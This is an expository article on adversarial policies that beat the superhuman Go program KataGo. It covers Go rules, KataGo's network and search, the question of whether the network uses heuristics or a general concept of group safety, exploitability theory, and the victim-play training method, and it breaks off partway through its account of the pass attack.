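# Adversarial attacks on superhuman Go programs and what they show about heuristics in neural networks

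## How Go is played and how KataGo chooses a move

Go is a board game in which two players place stones on a grid to surround territory and capture each other's stones. Since DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero in 2017, programs that combine a neural network with search have played it better than any human, and in 2022 KataGo was the strongest one the public could download. That year researchers began to train opponents specifically to beat KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave et al., 2023) describes one that won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a setting well above the best human play. It lured KataGo into forming one large ring of stones and then captured the ring. The same opponent loses to human amateurs, including novices. These results raise the question of what a network has learned about Go if it can play at that level and still lose in this way.

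### The rules

Black and White take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, 19 by 19 in a standard game. Stones of the same colour that are adjacent along the lines, not diagonally, form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an enemy group captures it and removes all its stones from the board. A group with one liberty left is in atari, meaning the opponent can capture it on the next move.

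The position below, on a 6-by-6 board, contains most of what a reader needs. X marks a black stone and O a white one.

```
    A B C D E F
 6  . X . X O .
 5  X X X X O .
 4  O O O O O .
 3  . O . O . .
 2  . X O X . .
 1  . . X X . .
```

Black's six stones at the top form one group with two liberties, A6 and C6. White has surrounded the group but cannot capture it. A white stone on A6 would have no liberties, while Black's group would still have C6, so the white stone would be removed immediately. The same is true of a white stone on C6, because Black would still have A6. Enclosed spaces like these are called eyes, and a group with two of them is permanently alive. KataGo's rules use a strict version of this idea, in which a group is pass-alive if the opponent cannot capture it even when its owner passes every turn. David Benson published a short algorithm in 1976 that finds all such groups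 on a board.

Few groups are that secure in the middle of a game. A group without two finished eyes may still be able to make them, connect to a living group, or capture some of the stones around it before it runs out of liberties itself. Sometimes two adjacent enemy groups both survive in a standoff called seki, in which whoever moves first loses stones. A group that cannot survive in any of these ways is dead, even while its stones are still on the board. The rules define only capture, so players work out whether a group is alive or dead by reading ahead through the moves both sides could still make.

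In the lower half of the diagram, the white stone on C2 is in atari. White can save it by playing at C3, which connects it to the nine white stones above, but Black can capture it by playing there first. The new black stone would then have one liberty, the point C2 that the capture has just emptied, so White could retake it there and restore the position in the diagram. Without a rule against it, the players could repeat these captures forever. This situation is called a ko, and the rules require White to play somewhere else before retaking. The superko rule also prevents longer loops by banning any move that recreates an earlier arrangement of the board.

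The experiments on KataGo use a precise rule set, which Tromp and Taylor (2014) state in ten short sentences in *The game of Go*. The game ends when both players pass consecutively. Under area scoring, each player then scores one point for each of their stones on the board and one for each empty point from which paths of empty points lead only to their colour. If both sides passed in the diagram, Black would have 12 points, ten for stones and two for the eyes. White would have 11, ten for stones and one for C3. The other 13 empty points lead to both colours, so neither player scores them. White also receives komi, a fixed bonus that makes up for moving second. Wang and colleagues set it at 6.5, so White would win this game 17.5 to 12.

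At the end of a game, human players usually agree which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Tromp-Taylor rules score the board as it stands, so a dead stone counts for its owner unless the opponent has captured it. Wang and colleagues used a slightly less strict version, the one used most often in KataGo's training, which removes a player's stones from the opponent's pass-alive areas before scoring. When the players differ in strength, the weaker one can play Black with a handicap of several stones, which means making several moves before White's first.

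### The network

KataGo combines a neural network that evaluates positions with a tree search that uses those evaluations to look ahead. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes both. The network has several output heads. The policy head gives each legal move a probability, which is a guess at how good the move will look after a search. The value head estimates the chance that the player to move will win. Another head predicts who will own each point of the board at the end of the game. This ownership forecast is the closest the network comes to an explicit prediction of whether a group will live, but KataGo uses it only as an extra training target and not to choose moves.

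A long stack of convolutional layers connects the network's input to its output. Most of these layers update the values at each point using only that point and its eight immediate neighbours, so information about a stone spreads one point further with each such layer. Wu also added a few global pooling layers, which compute averages and maxima over the whole board and feed them back to every point. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers and keeps 256 values for each point. They call it Latest because it was the newest KataGo network with a reliable rating when they ran their main experiments.

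The input goes beyond the bare placement of the stones. It is a set of grids, 18 in Wu's first version and 22 in later networks, with one yes-or-no entry for each point. Several of these grids hold facts that ordinary hand-written code computes beforehand:

- which stones belong to a group with exactly one, two or three liberties
- which moves ko or superko forbids
- which stones the opponent can capture in a ladder, a chain of ataris from which the group never escapes
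- which areas are pass-alive for either player

A group in atari is therefore already marked in the network's input. Groups with four liberties and groups with fourteen are both unmarked, so the network has to learn to tell them apart. The inputs also don't indicate whether a group is safe, except in the extreme case of pass-alive areas. To test how much the Go-specific inputs matter, Wu trained a version without them and without two small endgame shortcuts. After about two days of training, it was rated about 160 points below the full version, so the inputs help, but most of KataGo's strength comes from elsewhere.

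### Training by self-play

KataGo learned from games against itself, starting from random play and with no human games. The search picks the moves, and each finished game supplies two kinds of lesson. The policy head learns to reproduce the result of the search, and the value head learns to predict who won. In simplified form, training adjusts the network's weights θ to make this quantity small:

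L = −1.5 · Σ z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ π*(m) log π(m) + k‖θ‖²

In the first sum, r runs over the two results, win and loss. The target z(r) is 1 for the result that occurred and 0 for the other, and ẑ(r) is the probability the value head gave that result. In the second sum, m runs over the legal moves. π*(m) is the share of the search that went to move m, after correcting for visits the program forced in order to explore, and π(m) is the policy head's probability for the move. The last term, with a small constant k, discourages large weights. The full version adds terms for ownership, the final score and the opponent's next move.

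KataGo's search usually finds better moves than its policy head would pick alone, so training the policy head to imitate the search improves it, and a better policy head improves the next search. The value head is harder to train because each game provides only one bit of information about who won. Wu added the ownership target for this reason. If KataGo loses a game because it misjudged one corner, the final result doesn't show which corner it was, but the ownership target identifies the points that the network got wrong.

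A program that plays only itself sees a narrow range of games, so Wu varied the rules, komi and board size from game to game. Five per cent of games gave Black a handicap of up to three extra moves on the full board. Another five per cent branched off early into odd openings, in which the program drew between three and ten moves at random and played the one the network rated highest. In 2.5 per cent of positions, it tried an alternative move and searched for the reply, so that the network would learn how to punish moves that a strong player would not make. Wu wanted KataGo to cope with the mistakes in human games, in which both sides often play badly. Any account of KataGo's later failures has to consider that its training data did contain strange positions, although these came from its own play and random variation, with no opponent looking for its weak points.

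The run in Wu's paper took 19 days on fewer than 30 graphics chips and produced 4.2 million games. KataGo then went through longer runs, the last of them on volunteers' computers. Wang and colleagues estimate that training the network they attacked took at least 15,881 V100 GPU-days (one V100 GPU-day is a day of computing on a single Nvidia V100 chip) and about 57 million games. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) later raised the estimate to 21,681 GPU-days by accounting for the heavier search in the volunteer run. The first attacks targeted convolutional networks, but KataGo is still being trained, and in July 2026 it had its first official release with support for transformers, a different network design. Its developers describe the new models as stronger than all earlier ones.

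### Tree search

KataGo can play a whole game using only the policy head, running the network once per move. In serious play, though, it builds a tree of possible continuations before each move. The root of the tree is the position on the board, and each child of a position is the position after one legal move. KataGo adds one position to the tree at a time, and each of these steps is called a visit.

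1. Starting from the root, the search moves to the child with the highest selection score, then to that child's best child, and so on until it arrives at a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. It adds this position and runs the network on it, which yields a value and a set of move probabilities. If the game has ended there, the actual result takes the place of the network's estimate.
3. It updates the averages and visit counts of all the positions along the path.

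The selection score decides where the search looks. For a position x and one of its children c, it is

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V(c) is the average of the value estimates for c and all the positions below it in the tree, from the standpoint of the player choosing a move at the root. π(c) is the probability that the policy head, given x, assigns to the move that leads to c. S(c) is the number of positions in the subtree that starts at c, which amounts to the number of visits to c, and S(x) − 1 is the total number of visits to the children of x. The constant α, 1.1 in Wu's paper, sets the weight of the second term. A child with no visits has no average yet, so the search uses its parent's average minus a small penalty. When the opponent is to move, the search takes the child with the lowest value of V(c) minus the second term, since the opponent wants the root player to do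 badly.

The first term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the policy head likes and the search has neglected, and it shrinks as their visits pile up. Suppose that the root has had 100 visits beyond its own evaluation, spread over three moves, with values on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win:

| Move | π(c) | S(c) | V(c) | Bonus | Selection score |
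|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 80 | 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.481 |
| B | 0.30 | 19 | 0.35 | 0.165 | 0.515 |
| C | 0.05 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.275 | 0.575 |

The next visit goes to C, although C has the worst average. If C's average is 0.30 after this visit, its score falls to about 0.484 and B gets the next one. The policy head strongly influences which moves are searched. A fourth move with a policy probability of one in a thousand would have a bonus of only 0.011 here, even with no visits, and the search might make thousands of visits to other moves before trying it. This is one reason why search does not always correct the network's mistakes.

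After using all its visits, KataGo chooses its move by visit counts. It picks each child of the root with a probability proportional to S(c) raised to the power 1/τ, where the temperature τ controls how random the choice is. Move A in the table would have an 80% chance with τ at 1 and more than 99% with τ at 0.2. Counts are a steadier guide than averages because a move collects many visits only if its value stays high as the tree beneath it grows. With only one visit there is no tree, and the move comes from the policy head alone.

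### How strong the attacked network is

Go players measure strength in Elo points. A player with a 400-point lead is expected to win about ten games in eleven. When Wang and colleagues estimated KataGo's strength, the best human player was rated 3,845 on goratings.org. KataGo has no rating there, so they had to estimate one indirectly, using other programs.

They started from Facebook's ELF OpenGo, which at 80,000 visits per move had won all 20 of its games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. They assumed that it would beat the best human at least nine times in ten, which puts it 400 points above that player, at 4,245. A later version was about 150 points stronger, and the best network in Wu's original paper roughly matched that version, so both would be rated near 4,395 at 80,000 visits. Without search, the attacked network won 27 of 3,200 games against Wu's network at 1,600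 visits, a gap of about 823 points. Raising Wu's network from 1,600 to 80,000 visits adds about 834 points. Subtracting both figures from 4,395 puts the attacked network without search at 2,738, the level of a weak professional.

| Visits per move | Estimated Elo | Compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | 2,738 | weak professional |
| 8 | 3,063 | among the top 500 in the world |
| more than 128 | above 3,845 | stronger than any human |
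| 512 | 4,500 | over 600 points above the best human |

Tseng and colleagues put the threshold for superhuman play lower, at 64 visits, but for later networks. They estimate that KataGo's networks of December 2023 and May 2024 have ratings of 3,951 and 3,967 at 64 visits, above the human record of 3,877. Their figures imply a rating of about 5,120 for the 2022 network at 4,096 visits, a setting used in much of the testing.

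This comparison with human ratings has weaknesses. Twenty wins in twenty games show, at 95% confidence, only that the win rate against those professionals is at least about 83%, while the first step assumes 90%. The later estimates by Tseng and colleagues start from 2,738, so any error in that figure carries over to them. A rough check agrees with the estimates, since a slightly older KataGo network playing without search on the online server KGS ranks among humans who are in the top 100 in Europe. Ratings there are imprecise, however, because people play less carefully than in tournaments and some may be getting help from a program. With a lot of search, the networks are so far ahead of humans that an error of one or two hundred points would matter little.

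Every link also depends on Elo being transitive, meaning that if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C by a margin that can be calculated from the ratings. This is a fair approximation among ordinary strong players, and some theorists have argued that games like Go become more transitive as skill rises. The opponents that Wang and colleagues trained break the assumption. No single rating can explain their results, because their wins over KataGo at 512 visits imply a rating above 4,500, while their losses to amateurs imply a rating below an amateur's. KataGo's rating therefore describes how it performs against opponents who are trying to play good Go, and puts no limit on how badly it can do against an opponent that is trying only to beat KataGo.

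## The difference between a heuristic and a general concept of group safety

KataGo's losses to weak opponents have two competing explanations. One is that its network judges groups by heuristics, rules that give right answers in ordinary games without computing what makes a group safe. The other is that the network has a general concept of group safety and sometimes applies it wrongly. Both are consistent with superhuman play and occasional blunders, so one lost group isn't enough to tell which is right. The two explanations predict different blunders, but working out which blunders each predicts requires an exact account of group safety to compare with the network's judgments.

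### Exact procedures

The simplest exact question about a group is how many liberties it has. Under KataGo's rules, an empty point that touches several of the group's stones still counts as one liberty. A flood fill, a standard programming method, finds the whole group and counts each liberty once:

1. Choose one stone of the group, mark it and put it on a list.
2. Take the oldest stone off the list and look at the points next to it. Mark each unmarked stone of the same colour and add it to the list. Mark each unmarked empty point and count it as a liberty.
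3. Repeat step 2 until the list is empty.

Here is a black group to try it on:

```
    A B C D E F
 6  . O O O O .
 5  O X X X X O
 4  O X O . X .
 3  O X X X X O
 2  . O O O O .
 1  . . . . . .
```

Starting from B5, the flood fill finds C5 and B4, then goes around the ring in both directions. It counts D4 at D5 and F4 at E4. D4 also touches D3 and E4, but the fill has already marked it and doesn't count it again. The two directions meet at E3, where the marks stop the fill from going around a second time. The fill finds ten stones and two liberties. Without marks, adding up the empty points next to each stone would give four. David Wu, KataGo's main developer, suspects that the network makes a similar double-counting error on rings.

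This group isn't safe, even though it has two liberties. If White plays F4, Black can capture the white stone on C4 by playing D4, but White then plays C4 and captures all eleven black stones.

Benson's algorithm answers a different question, which is whether a group is pass-alive. To apply it to Black's groups, first divide the rest of the board into regions, which are connected areas of empty points and white stones. A region is vital to a black group if every empty point in it is a liberty of that group. Then repeat two steps until nothing changes:

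1. Discard every black group that has fewer than two vital regions left.
2. Discard every region that borders a discarded group.

Any groups that remain are pass-alive. The ring above has only one vital region, C4 and D4. The area outside the ring isn't vital, because most of its empty points don't touch the ring, so the algorithm discards the ring. In the earlier diagram of a group with two eyes, the algorithm discards the two smaller black groups and then the large region around them. The six stones at the top keep both their vital regions, A6 and C6.

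Benson's test is exact, but few groups in real games pass it. In *An Improved Safety Solver for Computer Go*, Niu and Müller ran it on the final positions of 31 amateur games, where it proved only 16.9% of the points safe. Players usually need a weaker guarantee, that a group will survive if its owner answers each attack. Niu and Müller's solver searches the moves in enclosed areas for such answers, and it proved 51.3% safe. It doesn't handle seki or groups that depend on winning a ko.

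For safety in general, the only exact method is to read out the moves, which quickly becomes too much work. *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) analyses 83 full-board problems that specialised programs have solved, in which only a limited area matters. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, solved the whole game from an empty board, but only on boards of up to 30 points, compared with 361 on a full board. We therefore cannot expect a network to be right about every group, and the general-concept hypothesis has to allow for mistakes where the reading is hard.

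### How a heuristic survives self-play

A network has a general concept of group safety if it has an internal representation that changes when a group's safety changes and stays the same when only other things about the position change. This has to hold for unfamiliar shapes as well as common ones. A network that relies on a heuristic responds to features that usually accompany safety, so it misjudges safe groups that lack those features and unsafe groups that have them.

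A crude heuristic would be to call a group safe if it has at least ten stones and encloses some space. In games between strong players this would usually be right, because a group that large has had many chances to make eyes or connect to its neighbours, and its owner would have fought to save it. The ring in the diagram meets both conditions, but White can still capture it. A real network would combine many subtler cues, but they could fail in the same way.

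Training does little to replace such a rule if the exceptions are rare. As a hypothetical example, suppose the rule fails in one training position in 100,000, and the value head gives the actual result a probability of only 1% in those positions. Under KataGo's training loss formula, each failure contributes a loss of 1.5 × ln 100, or about 6.9, which is 0.000069 when averaged over all positions. The network could reduce its average loss by about as much by raising the probability it gives the actual result in ordinary positions from 70% to 70.003%.

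Self-play can also hide the error when an exception comes up. Because the same network plays both sides, both may evaluate a capturable ring as safe. The ring will then probably survive and its owner will probably win, so the result appears to confirm the wrong evaluation. Training can correct the error only if the search finds the capture often enough.

Ye, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*, studied whether transformers learn a heuristic or an exact method on a task that resembles the first half of a flood fill. They trained small transformers to tell which points in a random graph (a set of points joined by links) are connected by a path. The models were almost perfect on new graphs of the same kind, but on graphs made of two separate chains of ten points, they got almost none entirely right.

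To explain this, Ye and colleagues analysed a simplified transformer. With L layers, it can follow paths of up to 3^L links exactly. It can also use a shortcut, predicting that two points are connected if both have many links. Training strengthens the exact method when most of the training graphs are within the 3^L limit, and the shortcut when many are beyond it. The models that failed had two layers, which is enough to follow the longest paths in those chains, nine links, but they learned something other than the exact method. When Ye and colleagues restricted the training data to graphs within the limit, both the simplified and the standard transformers learned the exact method.

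This shows that there are many possibilities between the two hypotheses. One network can contain both an exact method and a shortcut, with training determining how much each contributes, and an exact method can stop working beyond a certain distance. The result doesn't show what KataGo learned, because KataGo has a different architecture and a harder task.

Whether a rule counts as a heuristic also depends on which cases it is meant to cover. *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025) found that transformers learned connectivity more easily on grids than on graphs made of separate chains. In these grids, a path connects two points exactly when one point's coordinates are all at least as large as the other's. Comparing coordinates therefore always gives the right answer on the grids, but it doesn't help on the chains. For Go, the relevant cases are all the positions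 an opponent can bring about with legal moves, however strange, because an adversary can choose among them.

### Four predictions

If the network uses heuristics, its errors should correlate with features that don't affect a group's safety. For example, adding stones to a doomed group without adding liberties might raise the network's estimate of the group's chance of living. A network with a general concept of group safety should give the same estimate before and after the change, as long as the added stones don't make the position harder to read.

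If the network uses a heuristic, its errors should also be concentrated on rare shapes, because training fitted the heuristic to common ones. If it has a general concept, errors should occur wherever the reading is long or the outcome is close, on common shapes as much as on rare ones. A fair test has to compare rare and common shapes of similar difficulty, since rare shapes may also be harder to read.

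The two hypotheses disagree about tree search as well, because search averages the network's evaluations of many positions. If it averages N of them, the result is roughly

t + b + e/√N

where t is the true value, b is the error that all the evaluations share and e is the typical size of the errors that vary independently. More search shrinks the last term and leaves b alone. With a heuristic, b would be large, since every position before the capture contains the same misleading shape. Search would then help only once it reached the capture itself, which could take very long if the policy head gave the capturing moves low probabilities. With a general concept, most errors would be independent and more search should help steadily.

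A failure of search doesn't prove that the shared error is about group safety. *Analysing KataGo* (Husna and Müller, 2025) tested KataGo on endgame puzzles in which most of the board was already secure and an exact solver could compute the best moves. In one puzzle, KataGo chose a winning move after about 1,600 visits, then switched to a losing one as the search continued. It gave winning and losing moves similar values, and more visits didn't separate them.

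The last prediction is about training the network on its failures. If the network uses a heuristic, it can learn the failures as exceptions, which would fix the shapes in the new data and few others. If it has a general concept and misapplies it, correcting the mistake on some shapes should also correct it on new ones. However, enough varied examples might turn a heuristic into a general concept, as changing the training data did for Ye and colleagues, so a network that passes this test may not have had the concept before the training.

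### Weaknesses known before the attacks

Go programs had known weaknesses before anyone trained an adversary against KataGo. Wang and colleagues list several, drawing largely on discussions with David Wu, but these weaknesses don't all support the same hypothesis.

Ladders are often the first tactic that beginners learn. One player keeps putting a group in atari and the other keeps extending it, so the group zigzags diagonally across the board, often for dozens of moves. It escapes if it runs into a friendly stone, and otherwise dies at the edge or against enemy stones. Each side has only one move to consider at each step, so working out the result takes many steps but is simple. Many programs still get ladders wrong, sometimes with thousands of visits per move, and even ELF OpenGo often mishandled them.

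Studies of what networks represent internally support the same conclusion. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (2022) tested how well simple classifiers could detect Go concepts from the activations of two networks. Of the four board patterns tested, ladders were the hardest to detect in both networks. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compared a purely convolutional network with one that also had transformer blocks, which let distant points exchange information directly. After training on the same million human games, the convolutional network recognised ladders with 59.15% accuracy and the mixed network with 80.01%.

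Ladders are too common for rarity to explain these errors. Changing the architecture while keeping the same data improved the results, which suggests that part of the problem is carrying information across the board. This looks more like a concept that works over a limited range than a rule that ignores relevant information, although the mixed network still got one ladder in five wrong.

Errors in counting liberties are better evidence for heuristics. Programs occasionally failed to detect that they or their opponent could capture a very large group on the next move, in slightly unusual positions that an intermediate human player would have judged correctly. Difficulty reading many moves ahead can't explain these errors, because the capture was one move away and a flood fill would have counted the liberties correctly. A rule fitted to ordinary groups, however, should fail on very large groups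 in unusual positions. Wang and colleagues describe these cases only briefly and give no error rates.

Complicated openings are a different kind of problem, because there may be no compact rule for finding the right moves. In Mi Yuting's flying dagger, a corner opening with a huge number of variations, a player has to find particular unusual moves to avoid falling behind. A program that fails here could simply lack experience of the variations. The same is true of Igo Hatsuyoron 120, a famous problem that all the leading programs failed. *Updates and a New Run*, from Jane Street, the trading firm where Wu worked on KataGo, describes a week of training on 28 graphics chips in which about 70% of the games started from positions in that problem.

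Mirror Go has even less to do with group safety. One player copies the opponent's moves on the opposite side of the board, and the opponent has to find a good move that breaks the symmetry. Programs usually find one during the game, so mirroring beats them only occasionally.

Wu repaired several of these weaknesses directly. He added hand-coded inputs for ladders and low liberty counts, and training positions for the flying dagger. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets*, the release notes for some of the resulting networks, between 5% and 10% of the data came from games that started from human and other outside positions. The notes warn that these networks might be slightly weaker against earlier versions, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely came up in self-play. KataGo also has logic that nudges it towards breaking the symmetry in mirror Go, as Wu explained in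 the forum thread *Mirror Go as white*. By default, this logic is active when KataGo plays but not when it analyses a game.

These repairs make KataGo's successes harder to interpret, because when it handles a ladder correctly, the answer may have come from the hand-written code rather than from what the network learned. Programmers also have to know about a weakness before they can write code to repair it. According to Wang and colleagues, nobody knew that ring-shaped groups could be exploited consistently until they trained their adversary.

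### A simple plan that KataGo often fails to carry out

Wang and colleagues also built a position by hand in which it is Black's turn and Black can force a win. Black's stones form several separate columns, with two empty points linking each column to the next. If White plays on one of these points, Black plays on the other and connects the two columns. If White plays elsewhere, Black connects any two columns that are still separate. Eventually Black's stones all connect and surround a large white group on the right, which Black captures to win. The plan is easy for a human to follow, but when KataGo plays both sides, Black loses 40% of the time.

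Wang and colleagues conjecture that the plan is difficult because it is long, since a single missed reply lets White cut through and win. If Black has to answer correctly n times and fails each time with probability p, it succeeds with probability (1 − p)^n. With 20 answers, a failure rate of only 2.5% would produce the 40% losses. KataGo also makes ordinary mistakes elsewhere. In Husna and Müller's matches against the exact solver, it started from won endgames where half a point decided the game, and in one of the two sets it kept the win 90.8% of the time.

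However, the length of the plan may not be a separate explanation. A player who understands that two columns with two points between them are effectively connected doesn't need to look ahead to the capture. Each of White's intrusions has one obvious answer, and the later ones are no harder to answer than the first. Only a player who doesn't understand the connection has to search through the whole plan to discover why the answer matters. On this view, KataGo's losses suggest that its network doesn't reliably recognise the connection, at least in a position so unlike a real game.

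Testing KataGo on versions of the position where the capture is fewer moves away could help separate these explanations. If KataGo missed the reply equally often at every distance, occasional slips would explain the losses. If it answered correctly when the capture was a few moves away but failed when it was far off, it would seem to be relying on search to reach the capture.

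## How weak opponents were trained to beat KataGo

KataGo's mistakes in the position with the separate columns don't show whether an opponent could make it fail from an empty board, where KataGo chooses half of the moves. A similar position that Michael Dennis devised by hand prompted Wang and colleagues to test this. They trained a second program to beat KataGo, and it succeeded without becoming good at Go.

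### Exploitability and non-transitivity

Game theory has a measure of how badly a player can do against an opponent who knows its weaknesses. The best response to a player is the strategy that gets the best results against that particular player. The player's exploitability is the amount by which these results exceed what perfect play by both sides would give. Suppose that a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, and that the players take each colour equally often, so perfect play averages 0. The exploitability of a strategy π is then

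E(π) = max over σ of u(σ, π)

where u(σ, π) is the average result of σ against π. A perfect player has an exploitability of 0, and a player that some opponent always beats has an exploitability of 1. Researchers can calculate this number exactly for small games, but not for Go, which has about 10^172 possible positions. Any opponent they do find sets a lower bound, however. If it wins a share w of its games, the exploitability is at least 2w − 1, so a win rate of 97.3% means at least 0.946.

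A high win rate against KataGo isn't enough to show a specific weakness, because a stronger Go player would also win most games. Wang and colleagues therefore also looked for non-transitivity, a loop of wins like the one in rock-paper-scissors, which *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives as the classic example. In this case, the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat beginners, and beginners beat the adversary. Since the adversary loses to beginners, it can't be beating KataGo through general skill. Wang and colleagues also tracked how much compute training took, because with enough training anyone could produce a stronger version of KataGo that beats the original.

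### Why researchers expected self-play to remove such loops

KataGo's training through self-play gave good reason to think it would be hard to exploit. According to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, self-play provably converges to a Nash equilibrium in zero-sum games without hidden information. In a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching strategies, and in a game like Go, an equilibrium strategy has an exploitability of 0. But the proofs cover idealised forms of self-play, which KataGo's training only approximates with a finite network and a finite number of games, so they don't show how exploitable KataGo still was after 57 million games.

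Self-play trains each new version of a program to beat the current one. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (Balduzzi, Garnelo et al., 2019) points out that this assumes transitivity, meaning that a version that beats the current one also beats all the earlier ones. A program that learned rock-paper-scissors this way could go from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock without ever improving.

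Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues argued in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that this problem fades as players get better. They pictured a game's strategies as a spinning top. Its height represents overall skill, and its width at each height represents how many strategies of that skill beat each other in loops. The top is wide in the middle and narrows towards perfect play.

"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a loop of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. Each player can send at least 1,000 bits of information through its choice of moves before the result is settled, for example by where it plays on one half of the board. Strategies can use these moves to identify themselves to each other, and then win or lose on purpose according to any table agreed in advance. The strategies in this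 loop are all weak players, because they lose on purpose whenever the table requires it.

Czarnecki and colleagues analysed the narrow upper part of the spinning top using a simplified model in which strategies fall into layers, and every strategy in a higher layer beats every strategy in a lower one. If a program trains against opponents that cover a whole layer, a new strategy that beats all of them must belong to a higher layer. The highest layers are small, so a strong program needs few opponents to keep improving, and playing itself might be enough. They also ran tournaments among roughly 1,000 programs for each of several games and found the shape they expected. Their Go tournament, however, used a 3-by-3 board. The programs were standard search algorithms with different settings, and nobody had trained any of them to exploit another.

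KataGo's losses don't contradict the theorems. Czarnecki and colleagues acknowledged that real games don't divide into neat layers, so they used looser clusters. A stronger cluster beats a weaker one as a whole, but some of its members can still lose to members of the weaker one. KataGo may also be much further from perfect play than its rating suggests, at a level where many strategies still beat one another in cycles.

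### Earlier attacks

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues had trained opponents of this kind against simulated robots that learned sumo, penalty kicks and similar contests by self-play. The attacker could see the victim's actions but not its network. It could influence what the victim observed only by moving its own robot. In one contest, a runner had to get past a blocker. The adversarial blocker fell to the ground and never stood up, but it won 86% of the time, compared with 47% for a normal blocker.

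When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner won 99% of the time, so the blocker had been winning because of what the runner saw it do. Blockers that moved randomly or not at all won less than 1% of the time, so unfamiliar behaviour alone wasn't enough. Training the adversaries took less than 3% as many steps as training their victims. Gleave and colleagues concluded that even games that look transitive can contain loops, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, and they urged caution about self-play.

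Those victims weren't superhuman, and a small change in a robot's movements can be enough to topple it. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard et al., 2022) used a similar idea to estimate a Go program's worst-case performance. Its victim was a private copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo Zero. Wang and colleagues report that the trained opponent won 90% of its games when this copy played without search and 65% when the copy used 800 visits. They couldn't test the copy's strength themselves, so they estimated it from published results in three ways, with estimates ranging from the level of the top 300 human players to slightly superhuman.

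The attack in *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (Lan, Zhang et al., 2022) changes the position instead of playing against the victim. As Wang and colleagues describe it, adding two carefully chosen moves to a board could make KataGo play badly at fewer than 50 visits, even though the moves barely changed its estimated win rate at 800 visits. Wang and colleagues consider this unrealistic because an attacker who could force moves on KataGo could make it resign. Their own adversary can only place stones and pass, like any other player.

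### Training against a frozen victim

Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker can run the victim's network on any position and see the output, but can't read its weights. Anyone with a copy of a Go program has at least this much access. The researchers also assumed that the victim doesn't change, as is usual for a released program. A fixed victim can be treated as part of the adversary's environment, so ordinary methods for training a single program apply.

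They adapted KataGo's training procedure into what they call victim-play:

1. The adversary plays games against the frozen victim and chooses its moves with a tree search.
2. The positions in which it was the adversary's turn become training data. The victim's turns are left out, because the aim is to exploit the victim and not to imitate it.
3. Training updates the adversary's network on this data, much as KataGo's own training does.
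4. Once the adversary wins often enough, a stronger victim takes over and the process repeats.

The adversary's network is small, with 6 blocks of layers and 96 values per point. It uses about 1/48 as much computation to evaluate a position as the victim's 40-block network. Its training starts from random weights, partly because the attacker can't copy the victim's weights and partly to steer training toward finding weaknesses instead of producing a slightly better KataGo. The adversary loses almost every game at first, but it can learn from those losses because it is also trained to predict other things, such as who owns each point at the end.

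The tree search needed a bigger change. In self-play, a program can use its own network to predict the opponent's moves, because the opponent is a copy of itself. The adversary faces a different player, so Wang and colleagues wrote a search called A-MCTS-S (adversarial Monte Carlo tree search, sampling version). On the victim's turns in the tree, the search runs the victim's network and samples a move from its policy head. On the adversary's turns, it uses KataGo's selection score, except that the averages and visit counts ignore unfinished positions where the victim is to move. The adversary's network never trains on such positions, so its estimates for them would be unreliable.

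Suppose the adversary can set a trap, a move that wins unless the victim finds one particular reply, and the victim's policy head gives that reply a probability of 5%. An ordinary search models the opponent as looking for its best move, so visits accumulate on the saving reply and the trap's value falls towards −1. A-MCTS-S follows that reply in only about one visit in twenty, so it values the trap at about 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 and plays it. The trap can therefore be the adversary's best move against KataGo, even though it would be a bad move against a competent player.

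The prediction is accurate for a victim that plays without search, but it underestimates one that searches. Wang and colleagues examined ten games that the cyclic adversary lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it let KataGo rescue the stones. In some of these cases, the adversary delayed the capture because the simulated victim hadn't defended the ring.

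A variant, A-MCTS-R, avoids this error by running the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits. An adversary using 600 visits against a victim using 4,096 would need about 2.5 million visits per move. Wang and colleagues therefore trained with A-MCTS-S and used the recursive version only in some tests. Giving the adversary more visits didn't help much. Against a victim with 4,096 visits, it did best with 128 to 600, which suggests that it relies more on what it has learned about KataGo than on reading far ahead.

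The sequence of victims, called a curriculum, gives the untrained adversary an opponent it can beat. KataGo's developers have released networks from every stage of its training, so Wang and colleagues could start with an early, weak one. After the adversary reached the strongest network, they made that network harder to beat by letting it search more.

### The pass attack

The first adversary trained against six KataGo networks, none of which used search. The earliest network dated from about a quarter of the way through KataGo's training, and the adversary moved on to the next one whenever it won more than half of its games. After 20.4 V100 GPU-days, it won 99.9% of its games against Latest, the 40-block network, which played without search.

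This adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves scattered stones in the much larger area that KataGo controls. Human players would treat those stones as dead, remove them and award KataGo an easy win. KataGo passes as if the game were already won. The adversary passes too, which ends the game, and the rules score the board with the dead stones still on it. The empty points around those stones connect to both colours, so KataGo gets nothing for them, while the adversary's corner counts in full.

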